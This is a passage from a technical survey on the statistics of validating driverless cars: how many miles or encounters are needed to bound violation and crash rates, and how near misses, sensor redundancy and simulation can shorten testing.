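The most serious weakness is that neither method takes harm into account. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that existing results on unseen types give only their total probability, not the probability of each one. They don't measure danger either. If unseen types make up 0.4 percent of encounters, and each such encounter is 100 times as likely to injure someone as an ordinary one, they would cause about 29 percent of injuries. If each were 1,000 times as likely to injure someone, they would cause about 80 percent. The 10,000 recorded encounters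 don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

One way around this is to apply Good-Turing to injury crashes instead of encounters. If 200 injury crashes include 30 types that appear only once, about 15 percent of future injury crashes will be of a type not found among the 200, even if such situations make up only a tiny share of driving. Human drivers have enough crashes for this calculation, but those crashes don't include failures unique to driverless cars. Using crashes of driverless cars would capture these failures, but the sample would be much smaller.

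## Estimating a violation rate from miles driven

Suppose a developer can send cars out on drives that are a fair sample of the domain. The simplest way to estimate how often they break a rule is to count the violations and divide by the miles driven. If the cars break the rule every few thousand miles, this soon gives a good estimate. If violations are rare, the count may stay at zero for years, and the developer has to work out what upper limit on the rate the violation-free miles support.

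### What a clean record proves

Assume that a car breaks a rule at a steady average rate of λ per mile and that one violation doesn't make another more or less likely. The number of violations in d miles then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k violations is

P(k) = e^(−λd) × (λd)^k / k!

For k = 0 this probability is e^(−λd). A car that averages one violation per million miles therefore has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without one, so a violation-free million miles is weak evidence that a car's true rate is lower than that.

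To show that the rate is below a limit A, a tester needs a distance that a car at or above the limit would rarely complete without a violation. If α is the largest probability of this that the tester will accept, then e^(−Ad) = α, and the distance is

d = −ln(α) / A.

The confidence is 1 − α. At 95 percent confidence the distance is 3.00/A, and at 99 percent it is 4.61/A. If the limit is one event per 100 million miles, close to the US road death rate, the car must drive 300 million miles without an event for 95 percent confidence, or 461 million for 99 percent.

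A test that permits no events is the shortest, but it fails many good cars. A tester can decide in advance to allow one event, in which case d has to satisfy e^(−Ad) × (1 + Ad) = α. At 95 percent confidence this gives 4.74/A, or 474 million miles. A car exactly at the limit passes any of the tests below 5 percent of the time, but better cars benefit greatly from the longer ones:

| Events allowed | Distance (million miles) | Pass rate, car with half the limit's rate | Pass rate, car with a tenth of it |
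|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,051 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 1,696 | 77% | Over 99% |

The formula applies to anything an observer can count, including violations, crashes and deaths, but it assumes that the observer misses none. Deaths rarely go unnoticed, whereas someone has to look for violations. If reviewers catch only half of the violations, a clean record must cover twice as many miles to support the same conclusion.

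### The RAND study

The best-known version of this argument comes from Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND. They asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves against human drivers, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They asked it in three ways:

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
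|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the zero-event formula. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

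The second row depends on how many events the testers have to see. The uncertainty in a count of x events is roughly √x, so the relative uncertainty is 1/√x. For a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 20 percent, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or 96. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to see 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years. Testers need 96 events whatever kind they are counting, so common events take far fewer miles to measure.

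For the third row, Kalra and Paddock supposed that the cars' true death rate was 20 percent lower than the human rate H. The required distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

where λ is the cars' rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and the 0.842 gives the cars an 80 percent chance of passing. Without the 0.842 the answer is 5 billion miles, but half of all such tests would then fail although the cars really were better. If the cars were only 5 percent better, the test would take 215 billion miles.

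The first row looks easier than the others because it assumes that nobody dies. Cars with a death rate 20 percent below the human rate would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only about a 9 percent chance of driving that far without a death.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that RAND's 5-billion-mile figure and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is correct in principle but hardly affects RAND's figure, because the cars would have about 43 deaths in that distance. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 5.1 billion miles. The error is serious when there is only one event, since the normal approximation puts the upper limit at 2.6 events and the exact figure is 4.7. With no events, the approximation puts the upper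 limit at zero, however short the drive.

Kalra and Paddock list reasons why their figures are optimistic. They treat the human rate as known exactly, although they cite a study suggesting that 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes go unreported. The death rate from human driving also fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car could meet an outdated benchmark. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars.

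Their practical argument has weakened since then because it depended on the size of test fleets. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, according to Fortune, and a fleet operating at that scale can cover the distances in the injury and crash columns. Most of the distances in the death column are still impractical, and no developer can drive such distances before its first release.

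RAND's figures concern total remaining risk, since a death counts whether or not the car broke a rule. Violations of a single rule can be much more common than deaths, and so easier to measure. A car must drive 3 million miles without illegally passing a stopped school bus to show that its rate of such violations is below one per million miles.

### From rear-end collisions to a test distance

The zero-event formula also gives the test distance in the ISO 21448 example of needless emergency braking, where the limit is the rate of human drivers' rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation, which starts from the average distance between those collisions,

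B = M / A_r,

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A_r is the number of rear-end collisions. The standard recommends using the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A_r, because this gives the longest distance and so the strictest requirement. The developer can multiply B by a safety factor, and can also adjust for collisions in which the driver in front had good reason to brake.

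With invented figures of 700 billion km and 200,000 rear-end collisions a year, B is 3.5 million km. A safety factor of 2 raises it to 7 million km, so the acceptance criterion is at most one needless braking per 7 million km. The last step is to multiply by −ln(α):

| Confidence | Test distance without needless braking | Chance that a system exactly at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 7.8 million km | 33% |
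| 95% | 21.0 million km | 5% |
| 99% | 32.2 million km | 1% |

The standard uses 67 percent confidence in its example but doesn't require any particular level. A developer could therefore choose 67 percent instead of 95 and cut the required distance by almost two-thirds. Betschinske and colleagues warn that people may see an unjustified reduction as negligence.

Comparing needless braking with collisions is stricter than necessary, because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision. But the comparison is lenient in another way, because it assumes that the brake prevents as many collisions as it might cause, and emergency brakes don't prevent every rear-end collision.

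### Why a failed test can't simply continue

Suppose the brake activates needlessly once, after 15 million of the planned 21 million km. The developer might propose continuing to 33.2 million km, the distance for a test that allows one such event (4.74 × 7 million km). If it doesn't do so again, the record will look the same as if the developer had planned that longer test from the start.

Extending the test after an event gives the system a second chance to pass. A system exactly at the limit passes the first test 5 percent of the time. Another 2.6 percent of the time, it has exactly one event in the first test and none in the extension, so the true error rate is 7.6 percent. A second extension, to the distance that allows two events, raises the rate to 9.4 percent. If the developer is willing to keep extending the test indefinitely, a system exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually.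 A developer who planned from the start to allow one event would keep the error rate at 5 percent, because the system could not pass at the shorter distance.

Starting again from zero after a failure has the same defect. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997), the source of the ISO formula, considers software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To show with 99 percent confidence that the software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, the operator needs 4,603 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Wright point out that if the operator keeps repeating this test, the software will eventually pass, however bad it is and even if nobody repairs it. With a 95 percent test, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

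### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows continual checking of the results without inflating the error. The tester states two possible rates, here the limit A and a better rate A/r, and tracks the ratio of the results' probability under A/r to their probability under A. Driving continues until the ratio rises high enough for the system to pass or falls low enough for it to fail.

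Let α be the chance of passing a system at the limit and β the chance of failing one at the better rate. After k events, the system passes once it has driven

d = [ln((1 − β)/α) + k × ln(r)] / [A × (1 − 1/r)].

Each event adds a fixed distance to the requirement. With α = 5 percent and β = 20 percent, the distances are:

| Better rate that the tester names | Distance with no events | Extra distance per event |
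|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the limit | 3.08/A | 2.56/A |
| Half the limit | 5.55/A | 1.39/A |
| 20 percent below the limit | 13.9/A | 1.12/A |

The test saves little or no driving when there are no events, since the ordinary test needs only 3.00/A. Its minimum can fall slightly below that if the tester accepts a larger β. Betschinske and colleagues therefore think the main benefit comes after an event. If one occurs at 1.5/A and the better rate is a tenth of the limit, the system can still pass by reaching 5.64/A without another event. This flexibility requires more driving than a test planned in advance to allow one event, which needs only 4.74/A.

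The saving is larger when the tester expects many events. To pass a car whose rate is half the limit at least 80 percent of the time, an ordinary test must allow up to 12 events and run for 19.4/A miles. Wald's test needs about 12/A miles on average for such a car, because the result is often clear early.

The tester has to choose the better rate, and choosing one close to the limit makes the required distance enormous. Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal that put the second rate above the limit instead of below it, so that the test compared a barely acceptable system with a clearly bad one. This shortens the driving, but a system slightly over the limit can pass far more than 5 percent of the time.

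### How a prior changes the distance

The tests so far limit how often a bad system passes, but they don't give the probability that a particular system is good. Bayesian statistics can be used to calculate that probability. The calculation starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown violation rate before the test, and updates it with the test results.

The simplest choice is a flat prior, which gives every rate equal weight. After d miles without an event, the probability that the rate is below A is 1 − e^(−Ad), so reaching 95 percent takes 3.00/A miles. This is the same distance as before, but the 95 percent is now a probability about the rate itself.

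Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians designed to have little influence on the result. It gives more weight to rates near zero. The probability that the rate is below A then reaches 95 percent after only 1.92/A. For a limit of one event per 100 million miles, that is 192 million miles instead of 300 million, although the car has done nothing differently. The two priors give closer answers as events accumulate:

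| Events seen | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/A | 1.92/A |
| 1 | 4.74/A | 3.91/A |
| 2 | 6.30/A | 5.54/A |
| 10 | 16.96/A | 16.34/A |

A car exactly at the limit completes a distance of 1.92/A without an event 15 percent of the time. A regulator who wants no more than 5 percent of such cars to pass should therefore reject this shorter distance, regardless of the probability calculation. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior unless developers agree on a standard way to justify another. But a flat prior is also an assumption, because it gives equal weight to a rate between 1 and 2 events per 100 million miles and to one between 1,001 and 1,002. Few engineers would believe that of a car they were ready to test.

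Bayesian methods can also predict the chance of future driving without an event. Littlewood and Wright consider this more useful than a bound on the rate, because 99 percent confidence in a bound doesn't show how bad the system might be in the remaining 1 percent of cases. With a flat prior, the probability that a car with d clean miles will drive another s miles without an event is d/(d + s). After 300 million clean miles, the chance of another 300 million is 50 percent.

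### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

Most engineers could not defend a complete prior, but they may be able to defend one or two statements about the rate. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to RAND's question.

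In the example, the developer aims for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, with a death rate ε of 1.09 per 10 billion miles. Simulation and checks of the safety systems before the road tests give the developer a probability θ that the car has met this goal. The developer's only other belief is that no car can have a death rate below one per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

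With no deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit p that the developer wants to rule out. This makes the possible bad cars as hard as possible to distinguish from good ones. The miles needed for a probability c that the rate is below p are

n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε).

If θ is 90 percent, the odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1. A 95 percent probability corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to raise the odds by a factor of only 2.1. If θ is 10 percent, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the driving has to raise them by a factor of 171.

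The same formula, extended to include a death, gives very different results. These are the miles required to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, with 95 percent probability:

| Starting belief | No deaths (million miles) | One death (million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 275 | 435 |
| Jeffreys prior | 176 | 358 |
| Worst case, θ = 90% | 69 | 1,555 |
| Worst case, θ = 50% | 273 | 1,757 |
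| Worst case, θ = 10% | 476 | 1,958 |

A strong prior belief reduces RAND's 275 million miles by about three-quarters. If θ were 95 percent, the car would need no road test, because the developer would already have the required probability. The method therefore depends on the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound. Few driverless cars have been in use long enough to provide such a record.

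One death raises the requirement for θ = 90 percent more than twentyfold. The developer said only that the car is probably at least as good as the goal, so under the worst prior the good car can now be almost perfect. A death in an almost perfect car would be extremely unlikely, so the death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one. The requirement therefore depends strongly on the assumed limit of perfection. If the best possible car had one death per 10¹² miles instead of 10¹⁵, the requirement would drop from 1,555 million miles to about 920 million.

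No amount of clean driving can prove a rate better than the goal under this method, because the developer stated no belief about how much better the car might be. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for another question. Under the prior above, bad cars are only slightly worse than the limit, which is the least favourable assumption for estimating the probability that a car's rate is below the limit. The same assumption may be far too favourable for estimating the average number of deaths, which depends on how far bad cars exceed the limit.

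### Counting encounters instead of miles

Many rules apply only occasionally, so most of the miles in a test provide no evidence about them. Miles driven without meeting a stopped school bus, for example, don't show whether the car would pass one illegally. For such rules, the tester should count encounters instead of miles, and the zero-event formula still applies. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car breaks a rule in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes 3.00/0.001, or about 3,000, encounters without a violation.

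The distance a car must drive to collect 3,000 encounters depends on the rule. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos) reports 6,316 cases of a vehicle cutting in ahead during more than 110,000 km of European highway driving, about one every 17 km. At that rate, 3,000 cut-ins take about 52,000 km, which a small fleet can drive in weeks. In the earlier invented example, a car meets a stopped school bus every 500 miles in a suburb and every 5,000 miles in a business district. Collecting 3,000 of those encounters would take 1.5 million miles in the suburb and 15 million in the business district.

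A car with a clean record per mile can therefore still have a poor record per encounter. A million clean miles in the business district include only about 200 stopped buses, so they show only that the car illegally passes fewer than 1.5 percent of the stopped buses it meets. In the suburb, the same car could commit 30 violations per million miles and still be consistent with that evidence.

When violations do occur, dividing their number by the number of encounters gives the estimated rate, but the number of violations limits its precision. If the Waymo cars in the 19 Texas school-bus incidents had met 1,900 stopped buses, the estimate would be 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 to 1.6 percent. If they had met 19,000, the estimate and both ends of the interval would be a tenth as large, but the interval would be just as wide relative to the estimate.

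The violation rate per mile also depends on the number of encounters per mile, which is uncertain. Betschinske and colleagues describe a rule from ISO 21448 for combining violations per encounter with encounters per mile. If the upper limit on each has 97.5 percent confidence, the product of the two limits has at least 95 percent confidence. The higher confidence level raises the requirement from about 3,000 encounters without a violation to about 3,700.

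The tester also has to define an encounter and record what went wrong in it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned path or intervenes. They count its decisions in one narrow set of conditions, such as a dry city junction by day at 10 to 15 m/s with a single software version. In their illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four errors: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. The 95 percent upper limit for the rate of missed dangers is about 1.3 per 10,000 decisions.

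If the log recorded only that there were four "failures", a cautious analyst might treat all of them as missed dangers, which raises the limit to 1.8. Salako and Muhammad warn that even conservative use of coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions about reliability. It is also difficult to judge whether an intervention was an error. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

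### What a software update does to earlier miles

The formulas assume that one implementation drives the whole distance, but developers update their software frequently. If evidence starts again from zero with every update, the mileages in RAND's death column become impractical to reach. The 100-car test fleet drives 3.65 million miles in two months. If developers released a new version that often, driving without any deaths would establish only that a version's rate was below 82 per 100 million miles, about 75 times the human rate. Driving 275 million miles in two months would take about 7,500 cars running without a break.

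Treating all the miles as if the latest version had driven them is no better, since a small change can introduce a serious fault. Zhao and colleagues offer a middle course that depends on φ, the probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to meet the requirement with θ at 90 percent. The new version then needs the following distance without a death:

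| Probability that the new version is no worse (φ) | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1 percent doubt adds 19 million miles. At 80 percent, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one needed from the start. The developer can't avoid this by ignoring the old version and applying its 69-million-mile requirement to the new one, because that figure depended on a 90 percent belief that the old version had met its goal. For the new version, the developer has stated only a belief about how it compares with the old one.

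More driving with the old version doesn't always help. In the worst case, the old version was almost perfect and the update made it worse. An almost perfect version would produce a long clean record, so such a record can't rule out that case. Beyond a certain point, each additional clean mile with the old version increases the distance that the new one must drive. The same calculation applies when a developer moves an unchanged car to a new city, where φ is the probability that the roads there are no more dangerous for it.

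A repair after a failed test is also an update. Littlewood and Wright examined a rule that treats the repaired software as new and repeats the original test. This rule ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes, so it may be less cautious than it sounds. They propose counting all the demands so far, including the failed one. With one failure, the reactor software in their example needs about 6,600 demands in total, instead of the original 4,600. If it failed on the 1,000th demand, it must complete about 5,600 more, so the second test is longer than the first. If it failed at the end of the first test, about 2,000 more are enough. They acknowledge that their rule doesn't allow for a repair that introduces a worse fault.

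One way to keep old evidence valid is to isolate the part of the car that changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple, separately verified safety system catches most of the main software's errors, the overall violation rate may stay roughly constant while developers update the rest. The argument is weaker if an update produces errors that the safety system was not built to catch. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes an EU project called CERTAIN, which is due to produce a method by 2028 for monitoring cars continuously after release, covering those that receive updates over the air.

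### Violations that come in clusters

The Poisson model also assumes that events are independent, but in a fleet that shares the same software they often aren't, as with the line of robotaxis that stopped because of an overloaded mobile network. An analyst who counts each stopped car as a separate event will underestimate the uncertainty. If 96 violations come in groups of four with a common cause, they carry about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the uncertainty is 40 percent instead of RAND's 20.

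A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe this dependence by Λ, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If failures are rare overall, a simple version of their model multiplies the required number of clean trials by 1/(1 − Λ). The 3,000 clean encounters become 6,000 when Λ is 50 percent and 30,000 when it is 90 percent. For the same average failure rate, a higher Λ concentrates the failures in fewer episodes, so a test is more likely to miss them all.

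Successes can be dependent as well. Salako and Muhammad illustrate their method with a sample log containing six consecutive decisions, apparently about one object, as the gap to it shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 m. At the recorded closing speeds, this takes about half a second. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes 3,000 decisions in five minutes, but five minutes of driving is too little evidence that it errs less than once in 1,000 decisions. Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is at best an approximation and recommend checking how much the conclusions change without it. A simpler precaution is to count each approach to an object as one encounter, however many decisions the software makes.

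## Estimating a violation rate from precursors and simulation

Counting rare violations is slow because nearly every mile passes without one. Engineers can estimate the rate sooner by measuring something more common, such as the situation that sets off a violation, the failure of one sensor out of two, or a near miss. They can also test mostly in difficult situations, where violations are more frequent, and then adjust for how often those situations occur in ordinary driving. Both methods infer the violation rate from other measurements, so the estimate is only as good as the engineers' understanding of how those measurements relate to the rate.

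### Splitting a rate into trigger and response

In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) consider a car that drives at a constant speed along a straight road and must stop for stationary objects. Its collision rate is the number of objects per km times the probability of hitting each one, which has the same form as encounters per mile times violations per encounter.

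Suppose the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. The car meets it if road statistics show fewer than one object per 100 km and detection tests show that the car fails to stop for fewer than one object in 1,000.

Each of these figures is an upper limit that might be too low, with probability α₁ for the objects and α₂ for detection. The product of the limits can be too low only if at least one of them is, and the chance of that is at most α₁ + α₂. Two limits with 95 percent confidence therefore give a product with at least 90 percent confidence. This is also why the ISO 21448 rule mentioned earlier requires 97.5 percent for each limit to reach 95 percent overall. The sum slightly overstates the chance of error because it counts twice the case in which both limits are too low. If the two studies use independent data, the chance that at least one limit is too low is α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂,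 which for two 95 percent limits is 9.75 percent instead of 10.

For a stricter target of one collision per million km, with 90 percent confidence, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that one study of about 16,000 approaches to objects and another of 26,500 km of observed road would be enough if the true rates were half the permitted ones. Each study would then have an 80 percent chance of success, so both would succeed about 64 percent of the time. A direct test would require 2.3 million km of driving without a collision. But the road in this example has only one object every 2,000 km, so a car would have to drive about 32 million km to meet 16,000 of them. The method saves driving only because engineers can put objects on a test track or in a laboratory, and those objects must be as hard to detect as the ones on real roads.

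Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar split for needless emergency braking. The trigger is the software's false prediction of a collision, and the response is its decision to brake. Take the earlier limit of one needless braking per 7 million km, and suppose engineers replay old recordings through the new software and get 3,690 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. With 97.5 percent confidence, fewer than one false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking, so the software can meet the limit with up to one false prediction every 7,000 km. If a new drive of 200,000 km produces ten, the upper bound on the expected number is 18.4, or one per 10,900 km. The brake therefore passes with 200,000 km of new driving, compared with 21 million km for the direct test.

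Recording 3,690 false predictions takes about 74 million km of driving if one occurs every 20,000 km. Estimating both the trigger and the response from the same drive does not help. If a drive of d km produces N false predictions and no braking, the limits are 3.69/N for the response and at least N/d for the trigger. Their product is at least 3.69/d, which is worse than the 3.00/d from simply counting. The developer gains only by reusing the recordings for successive versions. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the false predictions in the old recordings must then resemble those the new version will make on the road, and that there is no established way to correct for a difference.

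Developers can also break down the chance that a violation causes harm. Needless braking causes a rear-end collision only if another car is close behind and its driver can't react in time. Suppose a car is close behind in 20 percent of cases, and its driver can't react in time in 10 percent of those. Then one needless braking in 50 causes a collision. If one such collision per 7 million km is tolerable, one needless braking per 140,000 km is too, and the required test distance falls from 21 million km to 420,000 km. This calculation treats both percentages as exact. They can also depend on the system. If it brakes needlessly mainly in dense traffic, a car will be close behind more often than average.

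### Redundant sensors and shared failures

A car approaching an object has several chances to detect it. Suppose it takes three camera images and has a 1 percent chance of missing the object in each. It will miss the object in all three once in a million approaches if the errors are independent, but once in 100 if the same cause spoils every image. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case when arguing that a car is safe, and independence when arguing that it is unsafe.

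The same question arises for a car with two separate detection systems, each able to trigger the brakes alone. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) starts from one death per 250 million km, roughly the German average. In its most favourable case, perception failures may cause deaths at a twentieth of that rate, or one per 5 billion km. Showing this directly with 95 percent confidence takes 15 billion km without a death. If the two systems fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, so each may fail once every 70,700 km. Showing this with 97.5 percent confidence for each system takes about 261,000 km per system. The combined distance for both systems is about 28,700 times shorter than the direct test.

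If the failures are correlated, the probability that both systems fail in the same kilometre is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the failure probability of each system and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for systems that always fail together. With p at one in 70,700, even a slight correlation makes joint failures much more common:

| Correlation | Distance per joint failure |
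|---|---|
| 0 | 5 billion km |
| 0.00001 | 2.9 billion km |
| 0.001 | 70 million km |
| 0.6 | 118,000 km |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between the errors of neural networks that classify small images, such as handwritten characters. Even when the networks differed in training data, design and starting values, the correlation was about 0.60. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent. These are toy problems, and the correlation between rare failures of real sensors could be much lower. But a developer who relies on the 28,700-fold saving needs a correlation of around 0.00001 or less. To check that directly, the developer would have to count joint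 failures, which are as rare as the events the method was supposed to avoid counting.

Bad weather can correlate the failures of otherwise unrelated sensors. Suppose two sensors fail independently in any given weather, and each misses one object in 100,000 in clear air and one in 100 in thick fog. If 0.1 percent of encounters happen in thick fog, each sensor misses about one object in 50,000 overall, and both miss the same object about once in 10 million encounters, almost always in fog. Multiplying the two overall rates would instead give one joint miss in 2.5 billion encounters. Engineers can avoid this error by estimating the failure rates separately for each kind of weather, provided they know which conditions matter.

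Some causes of joint sensor failure lie inside the car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that the assumption of independent failures holds reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps working. The assumption fails when software freezes or delays sensor data before the car combines it, or when a calibration error shifts the sensors' positions relative to one another, since every sensor may still appear to work. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that overlapping sensors are not independent if the car needs all of them to build its picture of the road.

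Redundancy can also increase needless braking, which calculations of missed objects leave out. If either system can trigger the brakes, the car brakes needlessly whenever either one makes a false detection. Requiring both to agree would reduce needless braking, but the car would then miss an object whenever either system did. Betschinske and colleagues add that a fully independent second channel is usually too expensive for something as complex as an emergency brake, so the method mostly applies to parts of a system.

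### Extrapolating from near misses

In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung (2022) uses near misses to estimate how often collisions will occur. The method is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the most extreme values on record and extends it. Engineers who design sea walls use it to estimate how often the water will rise above a level it has never reached.

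The method needs a number that rises as a collision gets closer. One candidate is the brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the braking the car can achieve. At 0.5 the car needs half its braking power, and at 1 it can only just stop in time. The analyst picks a threshold u, keeps only the events above it, and fits a curve with a scale σ and a shape ξ. The rate of events beyond some higher level x is then

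rate above x = rate above u × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

Suppose cars produce 200 events above 0.4 in 100,000 km, and the fitted scale is 0.08. The estimated distance between events that reach 1 depends almost entirely on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Distance between events reaching 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 135,000 km |
| 0 | 904,000 km |
| −0.1 | 524 million km |
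| −0.2 | They never happen |

With 200 events, the uncertainty in the shape is about ±0.14. If the best estimate is zero, the data are compatible with each of the first three rows, whose estimated collision rates differ by a factor of nearly 4,000. In the last row, the curve stops at 0.8, so the estimated collision rate is exactly zero, which is implausible for a real car.

*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) reports negative shapes for near misses at junctions with traffic lights, and the shape differed between junctions. A single curve fitted to all junctions could therefore hide a dangerous junction.

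In the best check so far, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied the method to a 250,000 km field test with human drivers and got a rear-end collision rate that was reasonable compared with crash statistics. This is encouraging because counting collisions over that distance would have given a very rough answer at best. But the result depended on the threshold. When they fitted the curve to only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly better than average. They attributed this to the drivers being trained testers, which may be right, but a poor fit could have produced the same result.

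The choice of measure also matters. Åsljung got more credible estimates from the brake threat number than from measures such as time to collision, probably because the brake threat number reaches 1 when braking can no longer prevent a collision, whereas time to collision reaches zero only at impact. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, also use the brake threat number, on field data from Volvo cars, and choose the threshold by optimising several criteria at once. They give confidence intervals for the average time between failures. Such intervals usually account for the limited number of near misses, but not for the possibility that the measure is wrong.

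As with encounters, analysts should count each near miss only once. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which uses sensor data from Waymo cars, takes only the lowest time to collision for each pair of vehicles.

Estimating collision rates from near misses assumes that both have the same causes. A car that follows too closely will have many slightly dangerous moments for every very dangerous one, so its near misses help predict its collisions. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian computes no threat before hitting her, so an analyst who uses the car's own measurements will leave such failures out of the estimate, however common they are. Åsljung recommends a measure that registers every kind of potentially dangerous situation, which would require a separate set of sensors for objects the car doesn't detect.

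Near misses may still be useful as a warning after release. In Åsljung's simulated fleet, a monitor based on extreme values stopped unsafe software much sooner than one that relied on actual failures. But calculating the threat by assuming constant acceleration produced four times as many failures as calculating it from what the vehicles had actually done.

### Simulating rare failures

Computers can simulate many more encounters than cars can drive, but plain random simulation is also slow. Estimating a failure rate with an error of about 10 percent requires observing 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that requires 100 million runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, one machine would take 32 years.

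Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur. Each failure then counts with a weight,

w = probability of the situation in real traffic / probability of the situation in the simulation,

and the estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of all failures divided by the number of runs.

Suppose that one in 10,000 vehicles cutting in ahead leaves a very short gap, and that the car under test hits 1 percent of these and none of the others. Its failure probability per cut-in is then one in a million. Engineers simulate 20,000 cut-ins and give half of them very short gaps. They see about 100 collisions and weight each by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, to correct for the oversampling. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million, with an error of about 10 percent. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs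 to achieve the same error.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that causes a collision in one of every 100,000 ordinary cut-ins. The true failure probability is then 11 in a million. There is a 90 percent chance that none of the 10,000 ordinary cut-ins in the simulation triggers the fault, which leaves the estimate at one in a million and its apparent error at 10 percent. In the other 10 percent of cases, a single collision with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate a hundredfold. Very unequal weights are therefore a warning sign, but the estimate can be far too low even without them.

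Researchers have applied importance sampling to simulated lane changes, and *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) applies it to following another vehicle. These manoeuvres suit the method because a few numbers, such as speeds and gaps, describe each encounter. Choosing what to oversample becomes harder as encounters take more numbers to describe.

In principle, the same correction would work for road tests. A developer could drive half the test distance in rain when only 10 percent of normal driving is wet, and give each failure in rain a weight of 0.2. Betschinske and colleagues found no published study that had tried this. Routes differ in too many ways for two or three weights to describe, and a route may have produced failures in the past for reasons unrelated to the features the engineers chose. Betschinske and colleagues see one safe way to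 reduce test driving, which is to leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive.

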